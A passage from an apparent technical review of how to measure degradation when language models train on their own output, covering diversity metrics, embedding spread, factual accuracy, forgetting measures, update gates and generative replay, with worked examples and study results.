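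Both measures depend heavily on the amount of text, since a longer text reuses more of its words. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds and measured every version with the same sampling settings. The final model used 43% fewer distinct words than the original in samples of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words, and 24% fewer in samples of 13,000 words. In samples of 1,000 words or fewer, it used more distinct words than the original, so an evaluator who used only short samples would have reported a gain in vocabulary.

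The measures also disagree when the amount of text is the same. Srivastava repeated the experiment with different temperatures for generating the training data. A temperature below 1 makes sampling favour likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature above 1 makes it favour them less strongly. The table compares the model after nine rounds with the original. Collision entropy is −log₂ of the probability that two words drawn at random from the text are the same.

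| Training temperature | Distinct words | Collision entropy, bits | Unique word pairs, change in share | Perplexity on a real novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 | −0.49 | 7.8 times higher |
| 1.0 | −43% | +0.94 | +0.02 | 3.8 times higher |
| 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | +0.34 | 8.1 times higher |
| 1.5 | +248% | +7.25 | +0.34 | 110 times higher |

At a temperature of 1, the model lost almost half of its vocabulary, but its collision entropy rose, and its unique word pairs and Self-BLEU barely changed. Collision entropy rose because common words became less frequent. "The" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%, and the ten most common words account for essentially the whole rise. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the count, the entropy fell instead.

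At higher temperatures, every diversity score improved, but the model became much worse at predicting real text. Incoherent text scores well on these measures because a random string of words rarely repeats a phrase. Three models in *Break Step* likewise became incoherent while their share of unique four-word phrases stayed high.

Srivastava found no pattern in the entropies that reliably identified degradation. Fine-tuning on human text also produced fewer distinct words and a less dominant top word, even though perplexity on the held-out novel fell by 40%. These experiments used literary text and models of at most 1.5 billion weights, so the temperatures at which each score changes direction may differ for larger models.

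The choice of unit to count can also reverse a result. When Srivastava trained a Chinese model on its own output, sampled at a temperature of 1.1, the share of Chinese characters in its text fell from 85% to about 2%, and mostly Latin letters replaced them. Collision entropy fell when computed over characters, because the Latin alphabet is small, but rose by 3.6 bits when computed over the model's tokens.

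Word counts are most useful for detecting crude repetition. In a small test in *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) mixed clean sentences with repetitive templates and found that vocabulary diversity tracked the proportion of templates almost perfectly. They expect this measure to fail on fluent machine text that keeps a broad vocabulary but loses rare phrases, though they have not tested this.

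### Movement of the average embedding

Embeddings respond to changes in meaning that word counts cannot register. The simplest embedding measure averages the embeddings of all outputs in a round and compares the result with the average from the start. If *a*₀ and *a_t* are the two averages, the drift is

1 − cos(*a*₀, *a_t*),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The drift is 0 when the averages point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. *Break Step* uses this measure with a fixed encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, and it registered the incoherent models that the phrase count had scored as diverse.

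The average doesn't measure spread. If half of a model's stories are cheerful and half are gloomy, and after ten rounds of updates all of them are neutral, the average may not have moved. A small movement is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because two samples from the same model have slightly different averages. An evaluator can estimate the baseline by sampling the original model twice.

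### The log-determinant of the Gram matrix

SIGMA, the method of Gu and colleagues, measures the spread of the embeddings in all directions at once. Suppose that the evaluator embeds *n* outputs as vectors *v*₁, …, *v_n*, each with *m* coordinates. The Gram matrix is

*G* = *v*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *v_nv_n*ᵀ,

an *m* × *m* table whose entry in row *a* and column *b* adds up the product of coordinates *a* and *b* over all outputs. Its eigenvalues *λ*₁, …, *λ_m* describe how far the outputs extend along *m* perpendicular directions. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so

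log det *G* = log *λ*₁ + log *λ*₂ + … + log *λ_m*.

If the outputs stop using even one direction, its eigenvalue goes to zero and the logarithm falls towards minus infinity.

Two adjustments make the number usable. Doubling the number of outputs without changing their spread doubles every eigenvalue, which adds *m* log 2 to the total, so Gu and colleagues subtract *m* log *n*. They also add a small constant *δ*, set to 0.001, to every eigenvalue, which keeps the logarithm finite when a direction disappears. The corrected score is

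*U* = log det(*G* + *δI*) − *m* log *n*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Drift is the change in *U* since the start.

A two-dimensional example with four outputs shows how it behaves. Each output's embedding is an arrow of length 1. Two arrows point above the horizontal axis and two point below it at the same angle. As the angle shrinks, the arrows approach a single line.

| Angle from the axis | Eigenvalues of *G* | Determinant of *G* | Corrected score *U* |
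|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2 and 2 | 4 | −1.39 |
| 10° | 3.88 and 0.12 | 0.47 | −3.52 |
| 0° | 4 and 0 | 0 | −8.29 |

The average embedding points along the axis in all three rows, so the cosine measure would show no drift. Using eight arrows at 45° instead of four raises the determinant to 16 but leaves the corrected score at −1.39.

The reverse can also happen. If all four arrows turn by 90°, the cosine similarity between the old and new average embeddings is 0, but the determinant does not change. A model that switched from varied text about cooking to equally varied text about tennis could therefore look stable when measured by the determinant.

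Gu and colleagues use an encoder with 384 dimensions, so the evaluator needs at least 384 outputs for *G* to have a nonzero determinant, and more for a stable estimate. If the outputs are independent draws from one distribution, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, however much text the model has produced in total. Halving any eigenvalue lowers the score by log 2, whether its direction is major or minor. This makes the score sensitive to narrowing that a reader might not notice yet, but minor directions may also reflect quirks of the encoder.

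The log-determinant can correlate strongly with word counts or only weakly. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, its correlation with the share of unique word pairs was 0.93 under restart and −0.17 under weight carry-over.

### Fluent text with wrong answers

All the measures so far compare wording, probabilities or embeddings, and a false sentence can score much like a true one on any of them. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked factual accuracy alongside fluency and variety. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned Google model, and 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens. In each round, the latest model wrote 64-token continuations for a fraction *s* of the passages (0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the run), and these replaced the originals in the training set. Each round made only half a pass over the data so that changes would appear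 gradually.

The researchers tested the model on 500 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, with 100 from each of five subjects covering history, geography, religion and general knowledge. They removed the answer letters and listed the possible answers in the question, so that a model could not score well by favouring one letter. They also measured perplexity, word entropy and the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and used a classifier to detect gibberish.

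Keisha and colleagues describe three stages in which the model first answers correctly, then gives wrong answers in the right format and with high probability, and finally stops producing usable answers. One history question asked about Spanish motives in the Americas, and the correct answer was territorial expansion. With a synthetic share of 0.25, the model still answered correctly in round 4 (probability 0.945). By round 6 it had switched to "Escaping oppression at home" (0.936), and it gave the same wrong answer in round 10 (0.982). With a share of 0.5, it had switched by round 4. With a share of 1, it was producing irrelevant fragments by round 4 and long strings of gibberish by round 10.

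They report all three kinds of measure for one comparison. They trained one series of models on general Wikipedia passages and another on passages about religion, and tested both on questions about world religions.

| | General passages | Passages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Word entropy | 4.2 to 2.5 | 3.5 to 3.3 |
| Final perplexity | about 170 | about 35 |
| Accuracy lost per round | 0.84 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

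Here the same series did worse by every measure. But neither entropy nor perplexity measures how many answers were wrong, and the perplexity of the model's own text was misleading. With a synthetic share of 1, perplexity on the model's own text stayed flat from round 5 to round 10 while perplexity on held-out text rose, because the model had become good at predicting its own mistakes.

An automatic check of meaning failed too. Keisha and colleagues used a second model to estimate whether each response followed logically from the correct answer. When the share was 1, this score rose late in the run, after the responses had turned to gibberish, apparently because long, rambling responses contained some of the same words as the correct answers.

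The test format also affected when collapse appeared to occur. On US history questions with a share of 0.5, accuracy over ten rounds averaged 72% in the short-answer format, 58% in ordinary multiple choice, and 41% when worked examples came before the question. Keisha and colleagues put the collapse at rounds 8, 7 and 6 respectively.

The study supports the point that a model can remain fluent while its answers become wrong, but its comparison of different shares of synthetic data is rough. An appendix defines the share the opposite way from the main text, and it is unclear whether each round restarted from the original weights. The sample answers for round 0 also differ between shares, although every run supposedly began with the same model. The experiments cover only one small model.

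### Choosing a combination

Each kind of failure leaves some measures unchanged and may even improve them, so the useful combinations pair scores with different blind spots.

| Failure | Measures that can detect it | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs shift to another subject or style but stay varied | Average embedding, MAUVE or FID, perplexity on real text | Log-determinant, unique *n*-grams |
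| Outputs narrow around the same centre | Log-determinant, self-BLEU, MAUVE or FID | Average embedding, generative perplexity |
| Rare words or subjects disappear | Distinct words at a fixed length, loss on rare real examples | Average perplexity, FID |
| Separate kinds of output merge | Wasserstein distance, MAUVE | FID, average embedding |
| Text becomes incoherent | Perplexity on real text, MAUVE, average embedding | Unique *n*-grams, word entropy |
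| Fluent answers become false | Questions with known answers | All the other measures in this table |

If a text model's probabilities are available, a reasonable minimum is to measure its perplexity on several real texts, count the distinct words in outputs of a fixed length, compute the average embedding and log-determinant of the same outputs, and ask it a set of factual questions. If the probabilities are unavailable, MAUVE can replace perplexity. The factual questions cover only the subjects that someone thought to include, and detecting forgetting requires separate tests.

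## Measuring the loss of earlier abilities

When each round starts from the previous round's weights, the training loss is measured only on the new data, so it can keep falling while the model gets worse at everything else.

### How an update overwrites old behaviour

A model with two weights is enough to show how learning a new example can damage an earlier ability. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs. Suppose it has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A new example then requires an output of 1 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. The model outputs 0.5, so training raises *w*₁ to 1 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because *w*₂ has no effect on the new example. The model now gets the new example right, but it outputs 1.5 instead of 1 on the old one.

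Weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted both examples. Training did not reach them because the loss did not include the old example, and the result would be the same whether the new example was real or synthetic. Generative replay addresses this by adding samples that stand in for the old data.

A classifier's accuracy can look steady while damage builds up, then drop quickly. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, and the margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. Damage can shrink the margin without changing the answer, which becomes wrong only when the margin falls below zero. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) tracked the margins on old tasks while an image classifier learned new ones. At the three points in training that it examined, the rank correlation between shrinking margins and lost accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.97.

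Models trained on one task after another do not always lose much of their earlier ability. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models lost less than 2% on earlier tasks when they were taught a series of tasks with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Sometimes they improved on the earlier tasks. Adding techniques designed to prevent forgetting often made the models worse.

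### The accuracy matrix

To measure forgetting, an evaluator tests the model on every task so far after each update and arranges the scores in an accuracy matrix. Here is one for three tasks, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 90 | | |
| After update 2 | 80 | 85 | |
| After update 3 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Let *A*(*t*, *s*) be the accuracy on task *s* after update *t*, and let *T* be the number of updates. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, which is 75% here. Backward transfer, which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, compares each old task's final score with its score just after the model learned it:

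backward transfer = mean over *s* < *T* of [*A*(*T*, *s*) − *A*(*s*, *s*)].

The score fell by 30 points on task 1 and by 10 on task 2, so backward transfer, the mean change, is −20 points. The mean excludes task 3 because no update has followed it.

The forgetting measure that Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues proposed in 2018 starts from the best score a task has had at any earlier point:

forgetting = mean over *s* < *T* of [max over *t* < *T* of *A*(*t*, *s*) − *A*(*T*, *s*)].

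This also gives 20 points, because both tasks scored highest at the start. If task 1 had instead scored 80, 90 and 60, the mean loss measured by backward transfer would be 15 points, while forgetting would still be 20. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as backward transfer with the sign reversed, so readers need to check which formula a paper uses.

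Low forgetting can mean only that a model learned little to begin with. On one stream of 50 image tasks, Li and colleagues compared their training method with L2P, an existing method for continual learning. L2P had less forgetting (9% against 14%), but its final accuracy was 19%, against 59% for theirs. In another experiment, two runs ended with an accuracy below 1%, but one showed 60% forgetting and the other 90%, because the second had learned each task better before losing it.

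An evaluator can distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn by testing the final model on both old and recent material. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that received a long series of factual corrections. With ordinary fine-tuning, the final model did much better on the latest quarter of the corrections than on the earliest, which indicates forgetting. With a method called WISE, it did about equally badly on both. The methods tested performed similarly between 50 and 200 corrections, but at 250 two of them fell to almost zero on both versions of one model, so a shorter test would have missed the collapse.

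The matrix also needs a row for the model before any updates, because a language model can often do part of a task already. Filling in every cell for a stream of 100 tasks requires 5,050 separate tests, so evaluators may test all the old tasks only at intervals.

### Losses that averages hide

Each score in the matrix is an average over many questions, so gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before an update. After the update, it gets 20 of those 60 wrong but correctly answers 20 that it previously missed, so its score is still 60. If the lost answers were about drug interactions and the new ones were about films, the model would be worse for a hospital.

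Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the two kinds of change separately. They also correct for guessing, because a lucky guess that later becomes an unlucky one looks like forgetting. Their correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among *k* options. Random picking produces *k* − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so if a fraction 1 − *a* of the answers are wrong, about (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) are lucky guesses. Multiplying the lucky guesses before the update by the error rate after it gives the number of right answers that chance alone would turn wrong. If *F* is the observed fraction of answers that went from right to wrong, the corrected figure is

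*F* − [(1 − *a*_before)/(*k* − 1)] · (1 − *a*_after),

or zero if the result is negative.

If the 100 questions had four options each, the 40 wrong answers before the update imply that about 13 of the 60 right answers were lucky guesses and that the model knew the other 47. With an error rate of 40% after the update, about 5 of the lucky guesses would turn wrong by chance. The other 15 or so answers that turned wrong are real losses, so in this example the model has lost nearly a third of the answers it knew, with no change in its score.

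The correction assumes that guesses before and after the update are independent. A model that always guesses option B when it is unsure will repeat many of its guesses, so the correction will subtract too much. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, which can change an answer even when the weights stay the same. Testing the unchanged model twice would show how often that happens.

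The study applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Most showed low to moderate forgetting, less than expected from earlier research on continual learning. Teaching models to follow instructions caused the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics often improved. Larger models generally forgot less. Each comparison covers a single stage of training rather than many rounds of the same loop.

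Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how models formatted their answers. One group of models trained on code showed high forgetting, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that some models gave a number where the test required the letter of an option, and others put the answer inside a piece of code. A user would still notice the problem, but a different prompt may fix it without retraining the model on the facts it seemed to have lost.

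### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting with facts that no model could have known beforehand. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to invent the facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on 20 of these facts, one at a time. For each fact they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and merged these weights into the model before starting the next. The model never saw the training text for earlier facts again.

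In one version, the training text repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it consisted of 24 varied examples that Claude generated, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

The test questions were new. Some asked the model to state the fact, and others required it to use the fact, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question. Immediately after learning one fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

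After all 20 facts, O'Neill and colleagues tested the model on the first 19:

| Training text for every fact | Strict accuracy on facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Varied examples | 46% |
| Answers that a copy of the model wrote with the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| Answers that the model wrote during training | 27% to 31% |

The last two rows come closest to a model training on its own output. Both used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher was a frozen copy of the current model, and only the teacher had the new fact in its prompt. Retention was better when the student generated the answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for them than when the student trained on answers the teacher had generated in advance. But both versions did worse than direct training on Claude's varied examples.

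The difference between repeated and varied text also appeared with a second set of invented facts, where the model retained 2.9% and 36.8% respectively.

Varied examples might help because they store a fact more firmly, or because they do less damage to facts already stored. To find out which, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of text separately for the first fact and the later ones. They repeated this for 24 first facts, with three random seeds each. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after all eleven had been taught.

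| | First fact: repeated | First fact: varied |
|---|---|---|
| Ten later facts: repeated | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Ten later facts: varied | 47.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the later text from repeated to varied raised retention by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing the text for the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). So for a developer who updates a model repeatedly, preparing one batch carefully may do little to protect what the model learned from it if a later batch is badly prepared.

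Varied examples may have caused less forgetting because they changed the weights less. Twenty-four training steps on one sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not equalise the two. Comparing updates of equal size would show how much of the benefit comes from variety itself. O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the remaining forgetting came from updates that overlapped in the same directions in weight space. A penalty reduced the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the facts barely changed (46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it).

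A model that fails questions about a fact may still retain some information about it. For each fact, the researchers tracked the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one standard statement of it, scaled so that 0 was the value for the original model and 1 was the value just after the model learned the fact. Among the facts learned from repeated statements, the final model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. The median in those cases was still 0.69, so most of the increase remained. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact that the model had learned later, so the model may have kept some information about the old fact but produced a newer one when asked. This evidence is indirect, since a higher probability for one sentence does not prove that anyone could recover the correct answer.

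The updates also damaged abilities unrelated to the facts. After updates on 20 facts with varied examples, accuracy on 100 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and answer formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model's accuracy at using a new invented fact given directly in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. Some of the apparent loss of individual facts may therefore come from a general decline in the model's ability to answer questions.

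### Models that write their own updates

SEAL, a system in which a model writes statements about a passage and then trains on them, has the same problem, though it works well for a single update. Zweiger and colleagues found that training on these statements raised accuracy on questions about the passage from 32.7% to 47.0%. Accuracy was 43.8% when they trained the model on statements about 200 passages together, so the weights could hold information from many passages at once.

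When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on eight passages one at a time, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. The reward that trained SEAL to write useful statements depended only on the current passage, so it did not discourage forgetting.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, extended the test to 100 passages and tried to reduce the damage. Their system, SCoL, uses statements that a SEAL-trained model has already written. For each passage, the model names up to ten of its 28 layers, and training changes only those. During an earlier training phase, the model learned to choose layers from a reward of the form

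reward = accuracy on the new passage − average loss on earlier passages,

where the loss is the fall from each passage's score just after the model learned it. In effect, this includes backward transfer in the reward.

| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Final accuracy on earlier passages |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
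| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, but after 100 updates it still answered fewer questions about the earlier passages than the model with no updates. The learned choice of layers added little to retention, since always updating the last ten layers worked almost as well. Its main advantage was in learning new passages.

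The table also shows why the forgetting measure is not enough by itself. SEAL lost about 12 points between learning a passage and the end of the stream, while SCoL lost about 15. SEAL did better by that measure only because it had learned so little.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) extends SEAL by letting the model design its own templates for the training text. It studies one passage at a time, so its results do not show whether the model retains earlier abilities.

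### Setting a budget for forgetting

Another approach is to check each update before accepting it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added a gate to SEAL that does this. (Their method is unrelated to Li and colleagues' method of the same name.) The gate measures the damage *f* that a proposed update would do and accepts the update if *f* is no greater than a budget *ε*. Otherwise, the software searches for the largest scaled-down version that fits the budget, and rejects the update if it does too much damage even at a tenth of its original size.

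Hoy and Celik tried three measures of damage, each with a limit: the drop in accuracy on questions about earlier passages (7 percentage points), the loss of confidence in the model's own answers (0.08 bits per token), and the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the update (0.7 bits per token).

Hoy and Celik ran each gate on 12 random sequences of eight passages. With the accuracy gate, the final model scored about 5 points higher per passage than the original model. The gain was about 3 points with the confidence gate and 2 with the KL gate. A stricter KL budget of 0.5 left the model about 2.5 points worse than the original. The average scores for individual passages had standard errors of roughly 5 to 10 points, so these results do not establish which gate is best. They also report no run without a gate, so we can't tell how much forgetting the gates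 prevented.

A gate of this kind guarantees only that each accepted update stayed within the limit on the material it tested. Small losses can still add up to a large one. If each update can lower the score on the same set of questions by up to 7 points, eight updates can lower it by up to 56. KL divergence can grow even faster than the sum of the steps. For two bell curves of equal width, it is proportional to the square of the distance between their centres, so two equal shifts in the same direction produce four times the divergence of one. In the experiment with a limit of 0.7 bits per update, the final model had diverged from the original by 1.56 bits.

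A developer could instead compare every proposed model with the original, which would limit the total change. But successive updates would eventually use up the allowed change, and the gate would start to block useful ones.

The gates can also miss damage outside the material they test. Hoy and Celik's accuracy gate used questions about earlier passages, so it might not have detected the decline in general abilities that O'Neill and colleagues found. The confidence gate can also fail because a model can become confident in wrong answers, as Keisha and colleagues found with history questions.

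Li and colleagues set a budget for the movement of the weights, and prove what it implies for a classifier's margins. Suppose that moving the weights a distance *d* changes any class's score by at most *C* · *d*. The score of the right class can then fall by *C* · *d* while a rival's rises by the same amount, so

loss of margin ≤ 2*C* · *d*.

If *C* is 1 and an update moves the weights by 0.1, any old example with a margin above 0.2 keeps its correct answer. The theorem applies to classifiers that compare an image's internal representation with a representation of each class, and it assumes that scores change this smoothly near the starting weights. It does not cover text generation. It also bounds the damage from only one task at a time, because the starting weights change after every task. It therefore does not establish what happens over a hundred tasks, which Li and colleagues studied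 experimentally.

### Reading a long stream

One method uses an optimizer, the part of the training software that sets how the weights change at each step. It adds a penalty to the loss that pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty strengthens while the weights are further from those values than the budget allows, and weakens once they are back within it. Training can exceed the budget temporarily, so the limit is softer than a gate.

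Li and colleagues tested it on 100 image-classification tasks with two new classes each. They started from a pre-trained image model and used LoRA. With Adam, a standard optimizer, the model ended with an average accuracy of 0.66%. With theirs, it reached 73.12%. In a run that they examined closely, average forgetting developed as follows:

| Tasks completed | Average forgetting | Average increase per task since the previous row |
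|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.15% | |
| 50 | 8.63% | 0.11 points |
| 100 | 9.88% | 0.03 points |

An evaluator who saw only the first two rows might have expected about 14% forgetting by task 100. The increase in average forgetting had slowed considerably by then, but the average can flatten while performance on the oldest tasks is still declining, because it soon includes each new task, which has had little time to be forgotten.

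Grouping the tasks by age helps check for this. At the end of the run, forgetting averaged 11.73% for the oldest third of the tasks and 12.40% for the middle third. Together with the overall figure, these imply about 5.5% for the newest third. The oldest tasks had been through many more updates than the middle ones but showed no more forgetting. This is better evidence of stability than the flattening average.

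Some of the measured forgetting probably comes from the growing number of classes rather than from changes to the weights. After the first task, the classifier had to choose between two classes, and by the end it had to choose among 200. Accuracy on the first task would tend to fall even if the model's internal representation stayed the same. A model trained on all the classes together reached 79.85%, so learning the tasks in sequence lowered final accuracy by about 7 points.

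The experiment shows that a model can keep most of what it learned when the same weights are updated many times. However, all 100 tasks used real images, so it does not test whether errors in synthetic data accumulate. An optimizer that pulls the weights towards those of the previous round would also help preserve any mistakes introduced in that round.

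## Protecting old abilities with samples the model generates

Generative replay puts substitutes for the old examples back into the training loss. In each round, the developer:

1. freezes a copy of the current model;
2. samples inputs that resemble the old data, either from the frozen copy or from a separate generator, and records the frozen copy's answers to them;
3. trains the live model on these samples together with the new data;
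4. starts the next round from the updated model.

The model with two weights described earlier shows why this can work. It had learned to output 1 when both inputs were 1, but lost that ability when it learned a new example. If a frozen copy supplies the old inputs and its own answer, training has to fit both the old and new examples, and it settles on weights of 1 and 0. Nobody needs to have stored the original example. But if the copy's answer had already drifted to 1.1, replay would have preserved that error.

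Replay mixes synthetic data with real data, so the synthetic share *s* is below 1, but the real data cover only the new task. If every round draws fresh samples from the latest model, the replace rule effectively applies to the old task.

### From digits to language models

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, introduced the method for deep networks. They paired an image generator with a classifier, which they called the solver. In each round, the new generator learns from the new images and from the previous generator's samples. The solver minimises

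(1 − *s*) · (error on new labelled images) + *s* · (disagreement with the old solver on generated images).

The system learned to recognise handwritten digits in stages, with two new digits in each. Without replay, the solver completely forgot the earlier digits, but with replay it did almost as well as a solver trained on the real old images. Random noise paired with the old solver's answers did not help, so the generated images had to resemble the real ones. The method lost some accuracy on photographs of house numbers, which are harder to generate.

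In a preliminary test, Shin and colleagues trained five generator–solver pairs in a chain. Only the first pair saw real digits. Each later pair started from scratch and learned from the previous pair's output. Accuracy on real digits was 98.81% for the first pair and 98.64%, 98.58%, 98.53% and 98.56% for the next four. Over four rounds of purely synthetic training, accuracy on this very easy task fell by a quarter of a percentage point.

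A language model can be both generator and solver. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to answer questions and to write complete training examples when given a special token. Before each new task, the model wrote examples of the earlier tasks.

If the model uses a single token to generate examples of all old tasks, the earliest tasks' share of the training data shrinks with each new task. Suppose the model writes one old example for every 100 new ones. During the second task, about 1% of the training data concern the first task. By the third, the model has learned mostly from the second task's data, so only about 1% of the old examples it writes concern the first task, which then makes up about 0.01% of the training data. Sun and colleagues gave each task its own token so that every old task would get an equal share, but the model sometimes wrote an example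 of one task in response to another task's token.

They tested the method on five tasks in sequence, from the largest data set to the smallest and then in reverse. The table gives the average score on all five tasks at the end.

| Old examples per 100 new ones | Largest task first | Smallest task first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| 20 generated | 74.3 | 76.9 |
| 5 real | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| 20 real | 76.0 | 78.2 |
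| All five tasks trained together | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Sun and colleagues concluded from the first order that 5 real examples help more than 20 generated ones. The reverse order gave the opposite result, so it is uncertain how many generated examples are needed to match one real example. In both orders, real examples did better than the same number of generated ones.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, had the original base model write the replay questions instead of the fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to damage a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt. Real examples from 1% of the training data served as a guide. The latest model then rewrote the answers. The researchers grouped the results into clusters, kept the samples nearest the cluster centres, and reused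 them in all later rounds.

After ten tasks, a model with 7 billion weights had a backward transfer of −1.56 points, compared with −53.64 without replay and about −4 when the developer kept 10% of the real data. The score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The questions always came from the original model, and each set of samples stayed fixed once made, so the old data did not go through ten rounds of copying even though the model went through ten updates. Keeping samples near the cluster centres may also have discarded unusual examples, and losing them would hardly change an average score.

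### Penalising changes in the model's predictions

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used a simpler form of replay, in which the model generates text without any stored examples or task descriptions. During fine-tuning, they minimised

loss on the new data + *λ* · KL(*p*_old ‖ *p*_new),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over texts *x* sampled from the old model, of

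log *p*_old(*x*) − log *p*_new(*x*).

It grows when the new model gives low probability to texts that the old one often writes.

Ordinary training on the same samples pushes the weights in the same direction as the penalty on average, because log *p*_old(*x*) does not depend on the new weights. But the penalty gives a less noisy signal because it compares the old and new models' probabilities for every possible next token, while ordinary training uses only the token the old model sampled as its target.

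Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Standard fine-tuning taught it the new material but made its predictions on general web text worse. LoRA taught it less and caused more forgetting. The KL penalty caused the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or generated by the model.

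The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model that Meta had trained to answer users' requests. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model still produced text resembling its original training data, including a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Marek and colleagues used such samples for replay while training the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Standard fine-tuning lowered the model's average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of that loss.

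They also tried replaying another developer's training data, since Meta had not published its own. With the KL penalty, this worked as well as the generated samples. Ordinary training on this data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model was learning two unfamiliar kinds of text instead of one.

A model can still lose some skills when the kind of text it writes is preserved. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, therefore tested abilities that the replay did not cover. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 1,024 medical exam questions, with replay based on four other benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four benchmarks not used in the replay.

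| Replay | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.01 | −4.38 | −3.50 |
| Real examples | −2.00 | −1.27 | −1.25 |
| Generated questions and answers | +0.61 | +0.31 | +0.76 |

When the largest model instead learned to classify a text's stance, the held-out average changed by −4.34 points without replay, +0.86 with real replay and +1.07 with generated replay. Replaying a single benchmark hardly helped (−3.99), so covering several tasks mattered. Generated samples may do well here because they match the model's style, so the model has less to relearn.

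Generated replay has also worked well on tables of numbers. In *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay*, García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2026) generated samples from compact summaries of past data and found less forgetting than with stored examples on most of their data sets.

Replay can still slow new learning if it replaces new data. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with replay samples, the largest drop on a held-out benchmark shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49 points.

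### The limit set by capacity

Even perfect replay cannot make a model store more than its weights can hold. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight for current language models. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can store 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

They used models of this size to see what happens as that space runs out. They first trained a model on various mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. No mixture produced a low loss on both languages, so the difficulty did not come from learning one language after the other. They then took two models of the same size and fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty. One had previously trained on about 120 million tokens (20 per weight), and the other on about 100 billion (17,000 per weight).

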